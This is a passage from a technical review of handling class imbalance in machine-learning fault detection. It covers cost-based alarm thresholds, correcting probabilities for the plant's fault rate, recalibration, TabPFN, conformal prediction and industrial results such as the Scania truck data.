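The threshold in the last row has the same effect as balancing the classes. Its cost here is nearly as low as the best threshold's, but only because the cost ratio of 50 happens to be fairly close to the imbalance ratio of 99.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general formula that includes the costs of correct decisions. The Scania costs don't include these, although a mechanic still has to check and repair a truck after a correct alarm. If this work costs 110, the second term of the denominator falls from 500 to 390 and the threshold rises to 0.025. If it costs 410, the threshold is 0.10, because an early warning then saves little. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different baselines. If the 500 for a breakdown includes the repair, the cost of a correct alarm has to include it too.

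Costs can also depend on timing. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (2024), which describes a later set of truck data, sets costs of 200 to 500 for missed failures and 7 to 10 for false alarms. For a two-class detector, these would put the threshold between 0.01 and 0.05. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* reduces the five original classes to "healthy" and "at risk", then chooses the threshold with the lowest total cost.

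The formula suits trucks because each truck needs one decision. For the pump, the engineer should combine the windows into one probability per day or per shift, then apply the costs to that probability.

Elkan also calculated how to get the same decisions with a threshold of 0.5 by changing the training set. The engineer multiplies the number of normal examples by p*/(1 − p*), which is 1/50 for the trucks and would leave 1,180 of the 59,000. But Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. The engineer can then change the threshold when the costs change, without retraining.

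The formula needs accurate probabilities. If a classifier ranks examples well but its probabilities are too extreme, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has a tool that searches for the threshold that minimises a stated cost. Having few faults again makes this difficult. At the Scania costs, each missed fault counts as much as 50 false alarms, so with ten faults in the validation data, the one or two with the lowest scores largely determine the threshold.

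### Correcting for the plant's fault rate

Prior shift is a difference between the fault rate in training and the fault rate in use, while each class looks the same as before. The prior correction replaces the old fault-rate term in the log-odds with the new one, so

odds in the plant = predicted odds × (plant's fault odds / training fault odds),

where the odds are p/(1 − p).

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of faulty and normal windows outputs 0.9, and faults make up 1% of windows in the plant. The predicted odds of a fault are 9, the training odds are 1 and the plant's odds are 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9 × (1/99) / 1 = 1/11, a probability of 8.3%. If faults had outnumbered normal windows 20 to 1 in training, the same output would give corrected odds 20 times smaller and a probability of 0.45%.

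The threshold can be corrected instead of the outputs. The last column of the table gives the uncorrected output at which an alarm becomes worthwhile, given the Scania costs and a plant fault rate of 1%.

| Training data | Fault rate in training | What an output of 0.9 means in the plant | Threshold for the uncorrected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fault rate as the plant | 1% | 90% | 0.02 |
| Balanced | 50% | 8.3% | 0.66 |
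| Tennessee Eastman, by samples | 91.4% | 0.8% | 0.955 |
| 20 faults per normal example | 95.2% | 0.45% | 0.975 |

Many models trained on simulated data produce such inflated outputs that the alarm threshold has to be raised, even when a missed fault costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The usual advice to lower the threshold for expensive faults is wrong for these models.

A diagnostic network needs the same correction for each class. The engineer multiplies each predicted probability by that class's share in the plant, divides by its share in training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of normal windows, damaged bearings and leaking seals outputs 20%, 50% and 30%. In a plant where the shares are 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%, the corrected probabilities are 97.6%, 2.2% and 0.15%. The most probable class changes from a damaged bearing to normal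 running, but the total fault probability of 2.4% still justifies an alarm at the Scania costs.

The formula assumes that faulty windows have the same distribution in the plant as in training, and that normal windows do too. Random undersampling satisfies this assumption, but SMOTE does not. Data from simulators and test rigs usually violate it as well, because the sensor readings are cleaner, the faults are often artificial, and every type of fault tends to appear equally often. If the plant has mostly mild faults and the simulator had mostly severe ones, the faulty readings will differ between the two, and a two-class correction can't account for that.

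The Scania competition avoided prior shift by drawing its training and test sets from the same source with similar class proportions. Correcting the fault rate would not be enough for a fleet operator, because the data contain no healthy trucks.

The formula also passes on any error in the original probability. If an overconfident network outputs 0.999 when the true probability with balanced classes is 0.9, the formula gives 91% instead of 8.3%. An error in the plant's fault rate also matters, though usually less. If the true rate is 0.1% rather than the assumed 1%, the result should be 0.9% instead of 8.3%.

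### Recalibrating on held-out data

Recalibration learns the correction from labelled examples that the network did not train on. It can fix overconfidence as well as a wrong fault rate, but the examples must include real faults. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the three best-known methods. In the table, z is the network's log-odds and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts log-odds to a probability.

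| Method | New probability | What it fits | Can it correct the fault rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | One number, T | No |
| Platt scaling | σ(αz + β) | Two numbers, α and β | Yes, through β |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never decreases | The height and position of every step | Yes |

Temperature scaling moves all predictions either towards 0.5 or away from it. An output of 0.5 has a z of zero, so it stays at 0.5 whatever T is. After balanced training, an output of 0.5 from the pump's network should be corrected to 0.01, which this method can't do. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles with class weights in a customer-churn dataset, while isotonic regression was best for four of the five models. The study attributes the failure to predictions that cluster at two extremes, but part of the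 reason is probably that temperature scaling can't shift all predictions in the same direction.

Platt scaling can correct exactly for undersampling, with α = 1 and β = −4.6 for the pump. But the original method, when applied to a classifier's probabilities, uses p in place of z. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) proved in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that this version cannot correct a model that has learned its undersampled data perfectly. A rise in p from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the odds of a fault by 11, but a formula that is linear in p treats it as a smaller step than a rise from 0.4 to 0.5, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The version with p works if the model's errors have a particular S-shape that pushes its outputs towards 0.5. Otherwise, Phelps and colleagues recommend starting from z and fitting a smooth curve instead of a straight line.

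Isotonic regression assumes only that the fault probability never falls as the output rises. It sorts the held-out windows by output and merges neighbouring groups whenever their fault rates are in the wrong order. If six windows in ascending order have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the third and fourth, and the new probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Every window that scores below the lowest-scoring fault gets a probability of exactly zero. This is dangerous when there are only a few faults, because a probability of zero never justifies an alarm, however expensive the fault.

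Published tests mostly measure calibration sets by total examples rather than faults, so they only roughly indicate how many faults each method needs. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 examples and found that Platt scaling beat isotonic regression below about 2,000, because isotonic regression overfits more easily. At a fault rate of 1%, 2,000 windows contain only 20 faults, so isotonic regression may need far more windows. However, *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found isotonic regression better with only tens of labelled examples and severe imbalance, so 2,000 is not a firm limit.

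Even if only the fault rate needs correcting, the variance of the estimated log-odds is again about 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, for n₁ faulty and n₀ normal examples. With 10 faults and 990 normal windows, the 95% interval extends from roughly half the estimated odds to twice the estimate. With 100 faults and 9,900 normal windows, it narrows to about 20% either side. Temperature and Platt scaling should therefore have at least several tens of independent faults, and isotonic regression preferably hundreds. With fewer than ten, the prior correction is safer if its assumption is reasonable, because it needs no held-out faults.

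Low calibration error doesn't show that a handful of faults was enough to calibrate the classifier. In Liu's most imbalanced dataset, each calibration set had only about eight minority examples, yet Platt scaling reduced the error after SMOTE from 0.019 to 0.004. Berta and colleagues point out that a program that always outputs the fault rate would also have a calibration error close to zero. They therefore judge each method by the change in the Brier score, which gets worse if the method makes the classes harder to tell apart.

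Their benchmark covers nearly 2,000 model-dataset combinations. For two-class problems, the most reliable methods were Platt scaling on the log-odds and two similar methods that fit a more flexible curve, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. Isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins its steps with sloping lines. Recalibration helped most with neural networks for images. For older model types on tabular data, no method was consistently better than leaving the probabilities unchanged.

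Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, also found that recalibration can do harm. They tested five methods on 21 classifiers. Beta calibration reduced the log-loss (the average cross-entropy on new data) in 67% of cases, but Platt scaling in only half. Some of the strongest models usually got worse, partly because the calibration set left less data for training. An engineer should therefore compare the Brier score with and without recalibration on a third set of data.

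### Threshold tuning compared with resampling and weights

*Balancing the Scales* (Abdelhamid and Desai, 2024) was an early large comparison, covering 15 types of model, 30 datasets and 9,000 training runs. Mean F1 was 0.556 without any remedy, 0.594 with class weights, 0.605 with SMOTE and 0.617 with a tuned threshold. The mean area under the ROC curve was between 0.862 and 0.866 in all four conditions, so the remedies hardly changed how well the models ranked positive examples above negative ones.

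Tuning the threshold worked best on 12 of the 30 datasets and SMOTE on 9, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the two neural networks, tuning the threshold worked slightly better than SMOTE, and class weights did no better than using no remedy. But the researchers left the threshold at 0.5 after SMOTE, so the study can't show what SMOTE adds when the threshold is also tuned.

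Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tested that combination. The study began with a widely used dataset of 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent, an imbalance ratio of 577. A random forest at the default threshold had an F1 of 0.861, the highest of any method. Tuning its threshold lowered F1 by 0.002, and SMOTE lowered it by 0.023. These results suggest that a good classifier needs no remedy for imbalance.

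Musayev then applied the same method to 45 other tasks with imbalance ratios from 1.5 to 178. Thirty of the tasks are synthetic, and the other 15 come from only three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer records and chemical analyses of wine. Each task had three test sets, and for each test set Musayev reserved a quarter of the remaining data for choosing the threshold with the highest F1. Musayev trained four types of model with up to four strategies each, which required 2,025 fits. The table shows the average change in F1 relative to a model with no remedy and a threshold of 0.5.

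| Model | Tuned threshold | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| All four | +0.059 | +0.076 |

The random forest had gained nothing from threshold tuning on the fraud data, but now it gained the most. SMOTE also went from harmful to helpful on average. However, it beat threshold tuning alone only because of the neural network, and it made the tuned results worse for the other three models. Class weights with a tuned threshold gained 0.055 on average, but the neural network's software did not support them.

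The neural network result matters most for fault detection, but the study doesn't explain it. The network was small (hidden layers of 64 and 32 units) and used early stopping. In scikit-learn, early stopping monitors accuracy by default, so training may have ended during the plateau in which a network has learned little beyond the class frequencies. SMOTE removes that plateau by balancing the data. If that explains the result, longer training might have achieved much of the same gain. In Abdelhamid and Desai's tests, SMOTE gave neural networks no similar advantage, although those tests did not combine it with threshold tuning.

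The benefit of tuning the threshold was greatest at moderate imbalance:

| Imbalance ratio | Mean change in F1 from a tuned threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | −0.009 |
| 5 to 15 | +0.045 |
| 15 to 40 | +0.120 |
| 40 to 100 | +0.100 |
| Above 100 | +0.045 |

Musayev suggests that the benefit falls above 100 because the validation data then contain too few positives to find a good threshold, but did not test this. Most of the tasks above 100 are synthetic.

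The worst-calibrated models did not gain the most from a new threshold, and the correlation between calibration error and the gain was only −0.09. Even a perfectly calibrated model can gain from a threshold below 0.5 because of how F1 is defined. F1 is 2TP divided by the sum of the number of alarms and the number of faults. An extra alarm on a window with fault probability p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold for a perfectly calibrated model is therefore half its best F1, which is 0.3 for a model that reaches 0.6 and approaches 0.5 only when the model separates the classes almost perfectly. The random forest on the fraud data fits this rule well, since half its F1 of 0.861 is 0.43 and its average tuned threshold was 0.42.

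This also means that the gains in F1 don't measure savings. With the Scania costs, the threshold should be 0.02 whether the model's best F1 is 0.6 or 0.9. Musayev acknowledges that F1 rarely matches real costs and that using realistic costs might change which strategy is best.

### What no threshold can fix

Moving the threshold selects a different point on the same ROC curve. In the vibration example with means of 0 and 2, detecting 90% of faults requires a false alarm rate of 24%, whatever the costs or the fault rate. A sensor that moved the faulty mean to 3 would reduce this to 4%. Recalibration has the same limit because temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Platt scaling with a positive α never reverse the order of two windows. Berta and colleagues note that no function of the model's outputs can improve its ability to separate the classes.

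In Musayev's fraud experiment, one model clearly needed more than a new threshold. Gradient boosting without a remedy had an ROC area of only 0.791 and an F1 of 0.589, and tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.057. With SMOTE and a tuned threshold, the ROC area was 0.972 and F1 was 0.842, so the data contained information that ordinary training had failed to extract.

The same can happen with a single type of fault. Suppose the pump's network has learned to recognise damaged bearings but gives leaking seals the same scores as healthy pumps. A threshold low enough to catch most of the leaks would also flag most healthy windows, so the threshold with the lowest total cost would miss most of the leaks. The overall ROC area may still be high if most of the faults are damaged bearings.

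An engineer can check for this by measuring the detection rate for each fault type on held-out data, at a false alarm rate the plant can accept. If the detection rate is high for every type, the engineer probably only needs to set the threshold. If it is low for some type, the network probably needs more training or more examples of that fault.

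## What do probabilistic models add?

Class imbalance affects probabilistic models too, because their outputs depend on the fault rate and they need examples of faults to learn from. They can add an assumed fault rate that the engineer can see and change, a warning when there is little evidence for a prediction, and a basis for passing doubtful cases to a person.

The name covers four quite different methods:

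- Class-conditional models learn what the readings look like in each condition and store the fault rate as a separate number.
- Bayesian neural networks and ensembles express uncertainty about a network's weights.
- Prior-fitted networks, such as TabPFN, train on synthetic datasets and then predict from a small table of real examples.
- Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible conditions, with a limit on how often the set is wrong.

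### Separate models of healthy and faulty machines

An ordinary network learns the probability of a fault directly. A class-conditional model gets there in three steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of readings from healthy machines.
2. Estimate the distribution of readings from faulty machines.
3. Combine the two with a fault rate, using Bayes' rule.

In the vibration example, both distributions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and 2. At a vibration level of 2, the density is 0.054 for healthy pumps and 0.399 for faulty ones. With a fault rate of 1%, the probability of a fault is

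0.01 × 0.399 / (0.01 × 0.399 + 0.99 × 0.054) = 7%.

For a plant where 5% of windows are faulty, the engineer changes the prior from 0.01 to 0.05, leaves both Gaussians as they are, and gets a fault probability of 28%. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the probability is 0.7%. Correcting a network's outputs for the new prior gives the same result, but requires knowing the fault rate of the training set.

Imbalance still causes errors in the second step, because ten faults give a poor estimate of the distribution. Suppose the model gets the faulty mean right but estimates the standard deviation as 0.7 instead of 1. About 12% of samples of ten give an estimate this low or lower. A vibration of 5 indicates one of the worst faults and should have a fault probability of 97%. The model gives it 28%, because its narrow Gaussian has almost no density at that level.

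A Bayesian version of the model handles this better because it averages over all the means and standard deviations that could plausibly have produced the ten readings. The result is a t-distribution, which has much thicker tails than a Gaussian. With the same ten faults and low estimate of 0.7, it gives the violent vibration a fault probability of about 95%.

More sensors make the problem harder. A Gaussian for ten features has ten means and 55 variances and covariances, and ten faults are too few to estimate them all. Naive Bayes avoids the covariances by treating the features as independent within each class and multiplying their densities. But if two sensors on the same housing give nearly identical readings, it counts the same evidence twice. A level of 2 on both sensors then gives a fault probability of 36%, compared with 7% from one sensor alone.

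Data from a machine with several operating modes also don't fit a single Gaussian. A Gaussian mixture adds several together, for instance one for each speed of the pump. K-means Bayes, an older method that researchers tried on the Tennessee Eastman process, combines Bayes' rule with K-means, which groups examples around k centres. A model that splits normal running into groups has to add their probabilities together before deciding. If three normal groups each have a probability of 0.20 and a fault has 0.40, choosing the most probable group raises an alarm, even though the pump has a 0.60 probability of being healthy.

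### Uncertainty about the weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, but many other sets would fit 100 faulty windows about equally well. A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over the weights, updates it with the training data and averages the predictions of all the plausible networks. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network. A common substitute is an ensemble of several networks trained from different random starting weights.

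An ensemble can separate two reasons for doubt. If network m outputs pₘ and the average output is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average on the right reflects overlap between the classes, which more data will not remove. The variance reflects disagreement among the networks, which usually shrinks with more data.

| Outputs of five networks | Total | Overlap | Disagreement |
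|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.122 | 0.128 |

An averaged output of 0.5 would not show whether the networks agree. If they do, the engineer may need a better sensor, whereas more examples may help if they disagree.

Neither part of the formula removes the effect of the fault rate. If every network has learned the exact posterior probability, their disagreement is zero, and the ensemble misses the same faults as a single network at a threshold of 0.5.

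### Ensembles in three industrial systems

Mohammadi and colleagues instead trained ensembles of networks only on fault-free data. This avoids class imbalance in training, but the method still has to handle unfamiliar conditions, like any detector of that kind. Each network predicts one sensor's reading from other signals, along with the variance of its own error. Each residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values, should react only to faults in a particular part of the system, so the pattern of alarms indicates where the fault is.

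If the networks' predictions differ more than they did on nearly all the training data, the method flags the conditions as unfamiliar and gives no fault decision. Otherwise it raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 2.576 times the predicted standard deviation, a limit that should give 1% false alarms if the errors are Gaussian. The limit therefore widens where the signal is naturally noisy.

The tests covered a simulated pair of water tanks, the system that doses urea into a heavy truck's exhaust, and the air path of a turbocharged petrol engine. The table compares the full method with a version that uses a fixed limit and does not check for unfamiliar conditions. "False alarms" is the share of fault-free samples for which a method ruled out normal running, and "missed" is the share of faulty samples for which it did not.

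| System | False alarms, fixed limit | False alarms, full method | Missed, fixed limit | Missed, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 50.9% |
| Engine air path | 2.5% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

The method reduced false alarms by a factor of about four, nearly all of it due to the variable limit, but missed more faults in every system. The check for unfamiliar conditions prevented some wrong alarms, meaning alarms from residuals that should not have reacted to the fault. These alarms would have sent a crew to the wrong part. But the rate of correct alarms, from residuals that should have reacted, fell further. In the tanks, the rate of wrong alarms fell from 9.1% to 2.2%, and the rate of correct alarms fell from 77% to 56%. In the other two systems, the rate of wrong alarms fell by less than one percentage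 point and the rate of correct alarms by about nine.

It is hard to tell whether the ensemble separated faults from normal running any better than a higher fixed limit would have. Mohammadi and colleagues did not compare methods at equal false alarm rates, because matching them would have meant tuning on fault data. They report that an aggregated diagnosis error fell in all three systems, but the formula multiplies errors in identifying a fault by the probability of detecting it, so a system that never raised an alarm would have an error of zero.

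The method also assumes that the prediction errors are Gaussian and that the networks are independent, although the networks all learn from the same data. It can adjust its limit for noise only if the inputs contain some sign of what causes the noise. An unusual value of a signal may cause no disagreement between the networks if that signal had little influence on the predictions during training. Mohammadi and colleagues also tried a one-class SVM in place of the disagreement check, and neither was consistently better. The SVM reacts to all inputs but works less reliably when there are many of them.

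The most serious difficulty is that a real fault can also look unfamiliar, in which case the check discards the samples the operator needs to see. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this could worsen detection in a system where fewer unfamiliar samples are harmless.

### A prior learned from other machines

When a machine has only a few recorded faults, a model can learn partly from similar machines. *UBMF* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for bearings and gearboxes. A neural network first learns to extract features from several diagnostic tasks. A class-conditional model then describes each condition by a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are uncertain, so its predictions follow a heavy-tailed t-distribution.

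For a condition with N examples and a sample mean x̄, the estimated mean is

(λη + Nx̄) / (λ + N),

where η is the mean expected from other tasks and λ is the number of examples that this expectation is worth. With λ = 6 and three examples of a fault, the new data get a third of the weight. With 60 examples, they get 91%.

Lian and colleagues tested UBMF on ten public datasets with one to five labelled examples per fault, using 100 randomly drawn tasks per dataset. It beat the best of three earlier methods on every dataset, by 42% on average. That average is misleading, because the gains ranged from 1% to 193%, with a median of 23%. Without the largest gain, on the Paderborn bearings, the average is 25%. These are relative gains in a standardised accuracy that can fall below zero, so a gain can look very large when the earlier method scored poorly.

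The experiments only modestly support the Bayesian part. Across the datasets, the full method had an average rank of 1.8 among five versions, compared with 3.3 for the version without the learned prior. But the other three reduced versions had similar ranks of 3.2 to 3.4, and on some datasets removing a component improved the results, which Lian and colleagues attribute to the randomness of training on so few examples. They also found high calibration errors with one to five examples, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy where such a guide would have been most useful. The test examples were balanced across conditions, so the accuracies don't show how many false alarms the method would raise in a plant where faults are rare.

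### TabPFN and the claim of immunity

TabPFN is a neural network for tables, such as a list of pump windows with a few features each. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, describe how this type of model works:

1. A program generates synthetic datasets from a wide range of artificial cause-and-effect models.
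2. The network receives the labelled rows of one dataset and predicts the hidden label of another row from it. Training repeats this over many datasets and minimises the cross-entropy loss.
3. For a real problem, the user supplies labelled examples, called the context, and an unlabelled row. The network outputs a probability for each class without changing its weights.

The result approximates Bayesian prediction. In effect, the network averages over the processes that could have produced the context and gives more weight to those that fit the context well.

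*HOLMES* (2026), a method for estimating manufacturing yield, uses TabPFN and calls it "immune to training instability under extreme class imbalance". This is correct in the narrow sense that the user doesn't train anything, so there is no initial drop in minority performance and no batches without faults. But the context still has a fault rate, which the network has learned to take into account.

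McDowell and colleagues measured the effect with TabPFN-2.5 on 11 two-class datasets. The contexts had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, with 5% to 30% in the minority class, and the test sets were balanced. The table shows the averages.

| Remedy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Threshold set to the minority's share | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Undersampling | 77.9% | 73.7% |
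| Synthetic minority examples | 69.1% | 40.7% |
| Oversampling | 62.1% | 25.9% |

TabPFN clearly favours the majority class at a threshold of 0.5, and moving the threshold corrects most of this. McDowell and colleagues also describe its probabilities as biased towards the majority when the context is imbalanced. Their test can't establish that, because even perfect probabilities would look biased on a test set whose class mixture differs from the context's. For example, if 10% of the context belongs to the minority class and the test set is balanced, half of the test examples that correctly receive a minority-class probability of 0.1 should be minority examples.

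Changing the threshold could not supply information that the context lacked. On one dataset with a context of 25 examples, reducing the minority's share from half to 10% left only two or three minority examples and lowered the area under the ROC curve considerably. On a stock-market dataset whose classes are nearly impossible to tell apart, balanced accuracy was about 50% with every remedy.

### What to put in the context

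Oversampling did more harm to TabPFN than it usually does to a network that trains on the data. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied six models of this type in *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models* and offer a likely explanation. The models learn from synthetic tables with independent rows, so they treat each repeated row as new evidence of where the inputs tend to lie. With 64 exact copies of each row, predictions for new inputs got worse in 41% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. The models predicted numbers instead of classes in these tests, so the match with fault detection is imperfect.

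The same problem could arise with overlapping windows from one damaged bearing. Liu and colleagues found that averaging repeated measurements usually worked better than supplying many of them separately. For a pump, an engineer might average the features over each minute of steady running.

A context of limited size can also contain too few faults. In the bankruptcy data of *V4FinBench* (2026), a random context of 10,000 companies contains only tens of bankruptcies. A random 10,000 of the 2025 hard-drive records would probably contain no failures. One strategy in *V4FinBench* keeps all the minority examples, groups the majority into clusters and keeps the real example nearest the centre of each cluster. The context then covers different kinds of normal behaviour with few rows. But its fault rate is much higher than in the original data, and the prior correction will be only approximate because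 the clusters change the distribution of normal examples.

### How well TabPFN copes with few faults

*Benchmarking Binary Classifiers Under Class Imbalance Without Rebalancing Techniques* (Nawaz, Ahmad and Khan, 2025) compared TabPFN with conventional classifiers as the minority class shrank. The study used 19 public datasets with 8 to 329 minority examples and imbalance ratios from about 2 to 671. It kept all the majority training examples and reduced the minority to 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 1% of its original size. In separate runs, it kept exactly one, three or five minority examples and repeated the random choice ten times.

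The other classifiers included decision trees, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and several tree ensembles. All used standard settings, and the researchers measured the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves by five-fold cross-validation, repeated twice. TabPFN had the highest average areas at every level, even with a single minority example. Decision trees and nearest neighbours deteriorated quickly once fewer than a quarter of the minority examples remained. CatBoost and LightGBM, two tree ensembles, stayed fairly stable down to 10%. Most classifiers improved considerably with three or five minority examples instead of one.

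Under the study's rounding rule, the 1% level leaves one minority example in 16 of the datasets and two in the other three, so it nearly repeats the single-example test. Some datasets also have few minority examples for testing. The smallest dataset has eight, so each fifth contains only one or two.

The benchmark is good evidence that TabPFN ranks examples well when one class is scarce, at least compared with competitors on standard settings. It doesn't show how many faults TabPFN would detect at a given threshold, and McDowell's results suggest that the number could be disappointingly low at 0.5. None of the datasets comes from machine monitoring, and Nawaz and colleagues caution that results may differ in specialised or larger applications.

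Later comparisons in other fields disagree about how large the advantage is. In an experiment on six loan datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 kept about 92% of its ROC area when defaults fell to 0.25% of the data, while CatBoost kept 88.7%. But *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve medical tasks and found no general advantage. *The Current Generation of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a critical review, concludes that the independent evidence does not yet match the benchmark claims.

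Industrial evidence is still sparse. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the developers' own report, lists 12 industrial uses, including early fault classification in rotating machinery, but the list doesn't show how detection changes as faults get rarer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of these models on two industrial engine datasets, varied the amount of training data and argues that engineers also need to know how the models behave under noise and changed conditions. The models also change quickly, and the developers had released a report on a newer version, *TabPFN-3.5*, by September 2026. An engineer considering TabPFN should therefore test the current version on the plant's own faults, with a tuned threshold and a well-tuned tree ensemble for comparison.

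### Sets of possible conditions

Conformal prediction can be added to any of these models, or to an ordinary network. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set that can contain "normal", "faulty" or both. A single guarantee for all windows would be useless for rare faults. If 1% of windows are faulty, the sets could leave out "faulty" every time and still be right for 99% of windows. The class-wise version gives each condition its own guarantee:

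1. Set aside labelled windows that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Sort the n faulty ones by predicted fault probability. For a 90% guarantee, take the value at position 0.1 × (n + 1) from the bottom, rounded down. With 99 faults, this is the tenth lowest.
3. Include "faulty" in the set for a new window if its fault probability is at least this value.
4. Do the same for "normal", using the held-out normal windows and the probability of normal running.

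On average, the set then contains "faulty" for at least 90% of real faults. The proof requires only that the new faults and the held-out ones are equally likely to appear in any order, which is true if they come independently from the same distribution. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poorly calibrated or the fault rate changes, but it may not hold if new types of fault appear.

The position in the second step has to be at least 1, so a 90% guarantee needs at least nine faults. With fewer, the method has to include "faulty" in every prediction set. Even with nine, the guarantee is only an average over many calibration sets, and a single calibration set can give a much lower rate.

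| Guarantee | Fewest held-out faults | Rate that one calibration set in 20 falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 72% |
| 95% | 19 | 85% |
| 99% | 99 | 97% |

With 99 faults and a 90% guarantee, the figure in the last column rises from 72% to about 85%. The faults must be separate events, not multiple windows from one bearing. For diagnosis, each fault type needs its own calibration examples, so a 90% guarantee for 20 types requires at least 180 faults.

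In the vibration example, with plenty of calibration data, a 90% guarantee gives the label "normal" below a level of 0.72, "faulty" above 1.28, and both labels in between, where about 14% of windows fall. At 99%, the range that gets both labels extends from −0.33 to 2.33 and contains 62% of windows, so somebody else has to decide most cases.

A set that contains only "faulty" also doesn't mean that a fault is 90% likely. The guarantee covers the share of faulty windows whose sets include "faulty", not the share of such sets that are correct. At a fault rate of 1%, only 7% of the windows labelled "faulty" alone would be faulty, because 10% of the healthy windows get the same label. To judge how likely an alarm is to be correct, an engineer still needs the posterior probability and the plant's fault rate.

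### When to ask a person

A calibrated probability can show when a manual check is worth its cost. The Scania costs are 10 for an unnecessary workshop visit and 500 for a missed fault. If the fault probability is p, raising no alarm costs 500p on average and raising one costs 10(1 − p). Suppose an expert can determine from the recordings whether there is a fault, at a cost of 3. The expert is then cheaper than either automatic decision when p is between 0.6% and 70%. If the expert costs 10, a manual check is never worthwhile, because the better automatic decision costs at most 9.8 on average.

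This rule assumes that p is right, which is doubtful when a model has seen only a few faults. Disagreement within an ensemble can be a separate reason to ask an engineer. The systems that Mohammadi and colleagues tested reached no conclusion on unfamiliar samples, which prevented some wrong alarms but also hid some faults. Sending those samples to an engineer would give another chance to find the faults.

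Lian and colleagues tested whether rejecting uncertain cases makes the remaining diagnoses more reliable. On five datasets where accuracy had been below 70%, accuracy was 88% to 94% when they kept only cases with confidence above 0.9. They do not list the share of cases rejected beside these figures, so it is unclear how many a person would have to examine. The number could be large, since referring just 1% of the pump's windows would give an engineer 8,640 recordings a day.

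## How well have the remedies worked on industrial data?

Applied studies usually report that a remedy for class imbalance improved their fault detector, sometimes by a large margin. They seldom check whether changing the alarm threshold would have worked as well. Of seven recent studies, which cover trucks, car batteries, a rocket valve, a wastewater plant and laboratory test rigs, only the rocket valve study made that comparison. In that study, changing the threshold worked as well as any other remedy.

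### Air pressure failures in Scania trucks

The Scania data include a test set of 16,000 trucks, of which 375 (2.3%) had a failure in the air pressure system. A missed failure costs 500 and an unnecessary check costs 10. Predicting no failures is 97.7% accurate and costs 187,500. Checking every truck costs less, at 156,250.

*Efficient Failure Prediction* (2025) applies ResNet-18, an image-recognition network pretrained on more than a million photographs, to truck sensor data. The researchers scaled each truck's sensor values to between 0 and 1, arranged them in a grid, coloured the grid and enlarged it to the size of a photograph. They then trained the network on images from 2,000 trucks, half of them with the failure, which amounts to random undersampling. They used cross-entropy loss without class weights.

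The table gives results on the test trucks. The two error rates follow from the published scores and costs. (The paper calls the detection rate "negative predictive value".)

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no failure" | 0% | 0% | 97.7% | 187,500 |
| Plain network on the raw numbers | 0% | 0% | 97.7% | 187,500 |
| Support vector machine | 39.2% | 0.1% | 98.5% | 114,110 |
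| AdaBoost | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 57,800 |
| Small image network, balanced data | 97.6% | 7.1% | 93.0% | 15,640 |
| ResNet-18, balanced data | 96.5% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 14,750 |
| RUSBoost | 95.2% | 3.4% | 96.6% | 14,330 |

The plain network never raised an alarm. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, had the highest accuracy but cost four times as much as ResNet-18. RUSBoost, a version of AdaBoost that undersamples the majority class before each round of training, cost slightly less than ResNet-18. It trained in seconds, while ResNet-18 took almost nine minutes.

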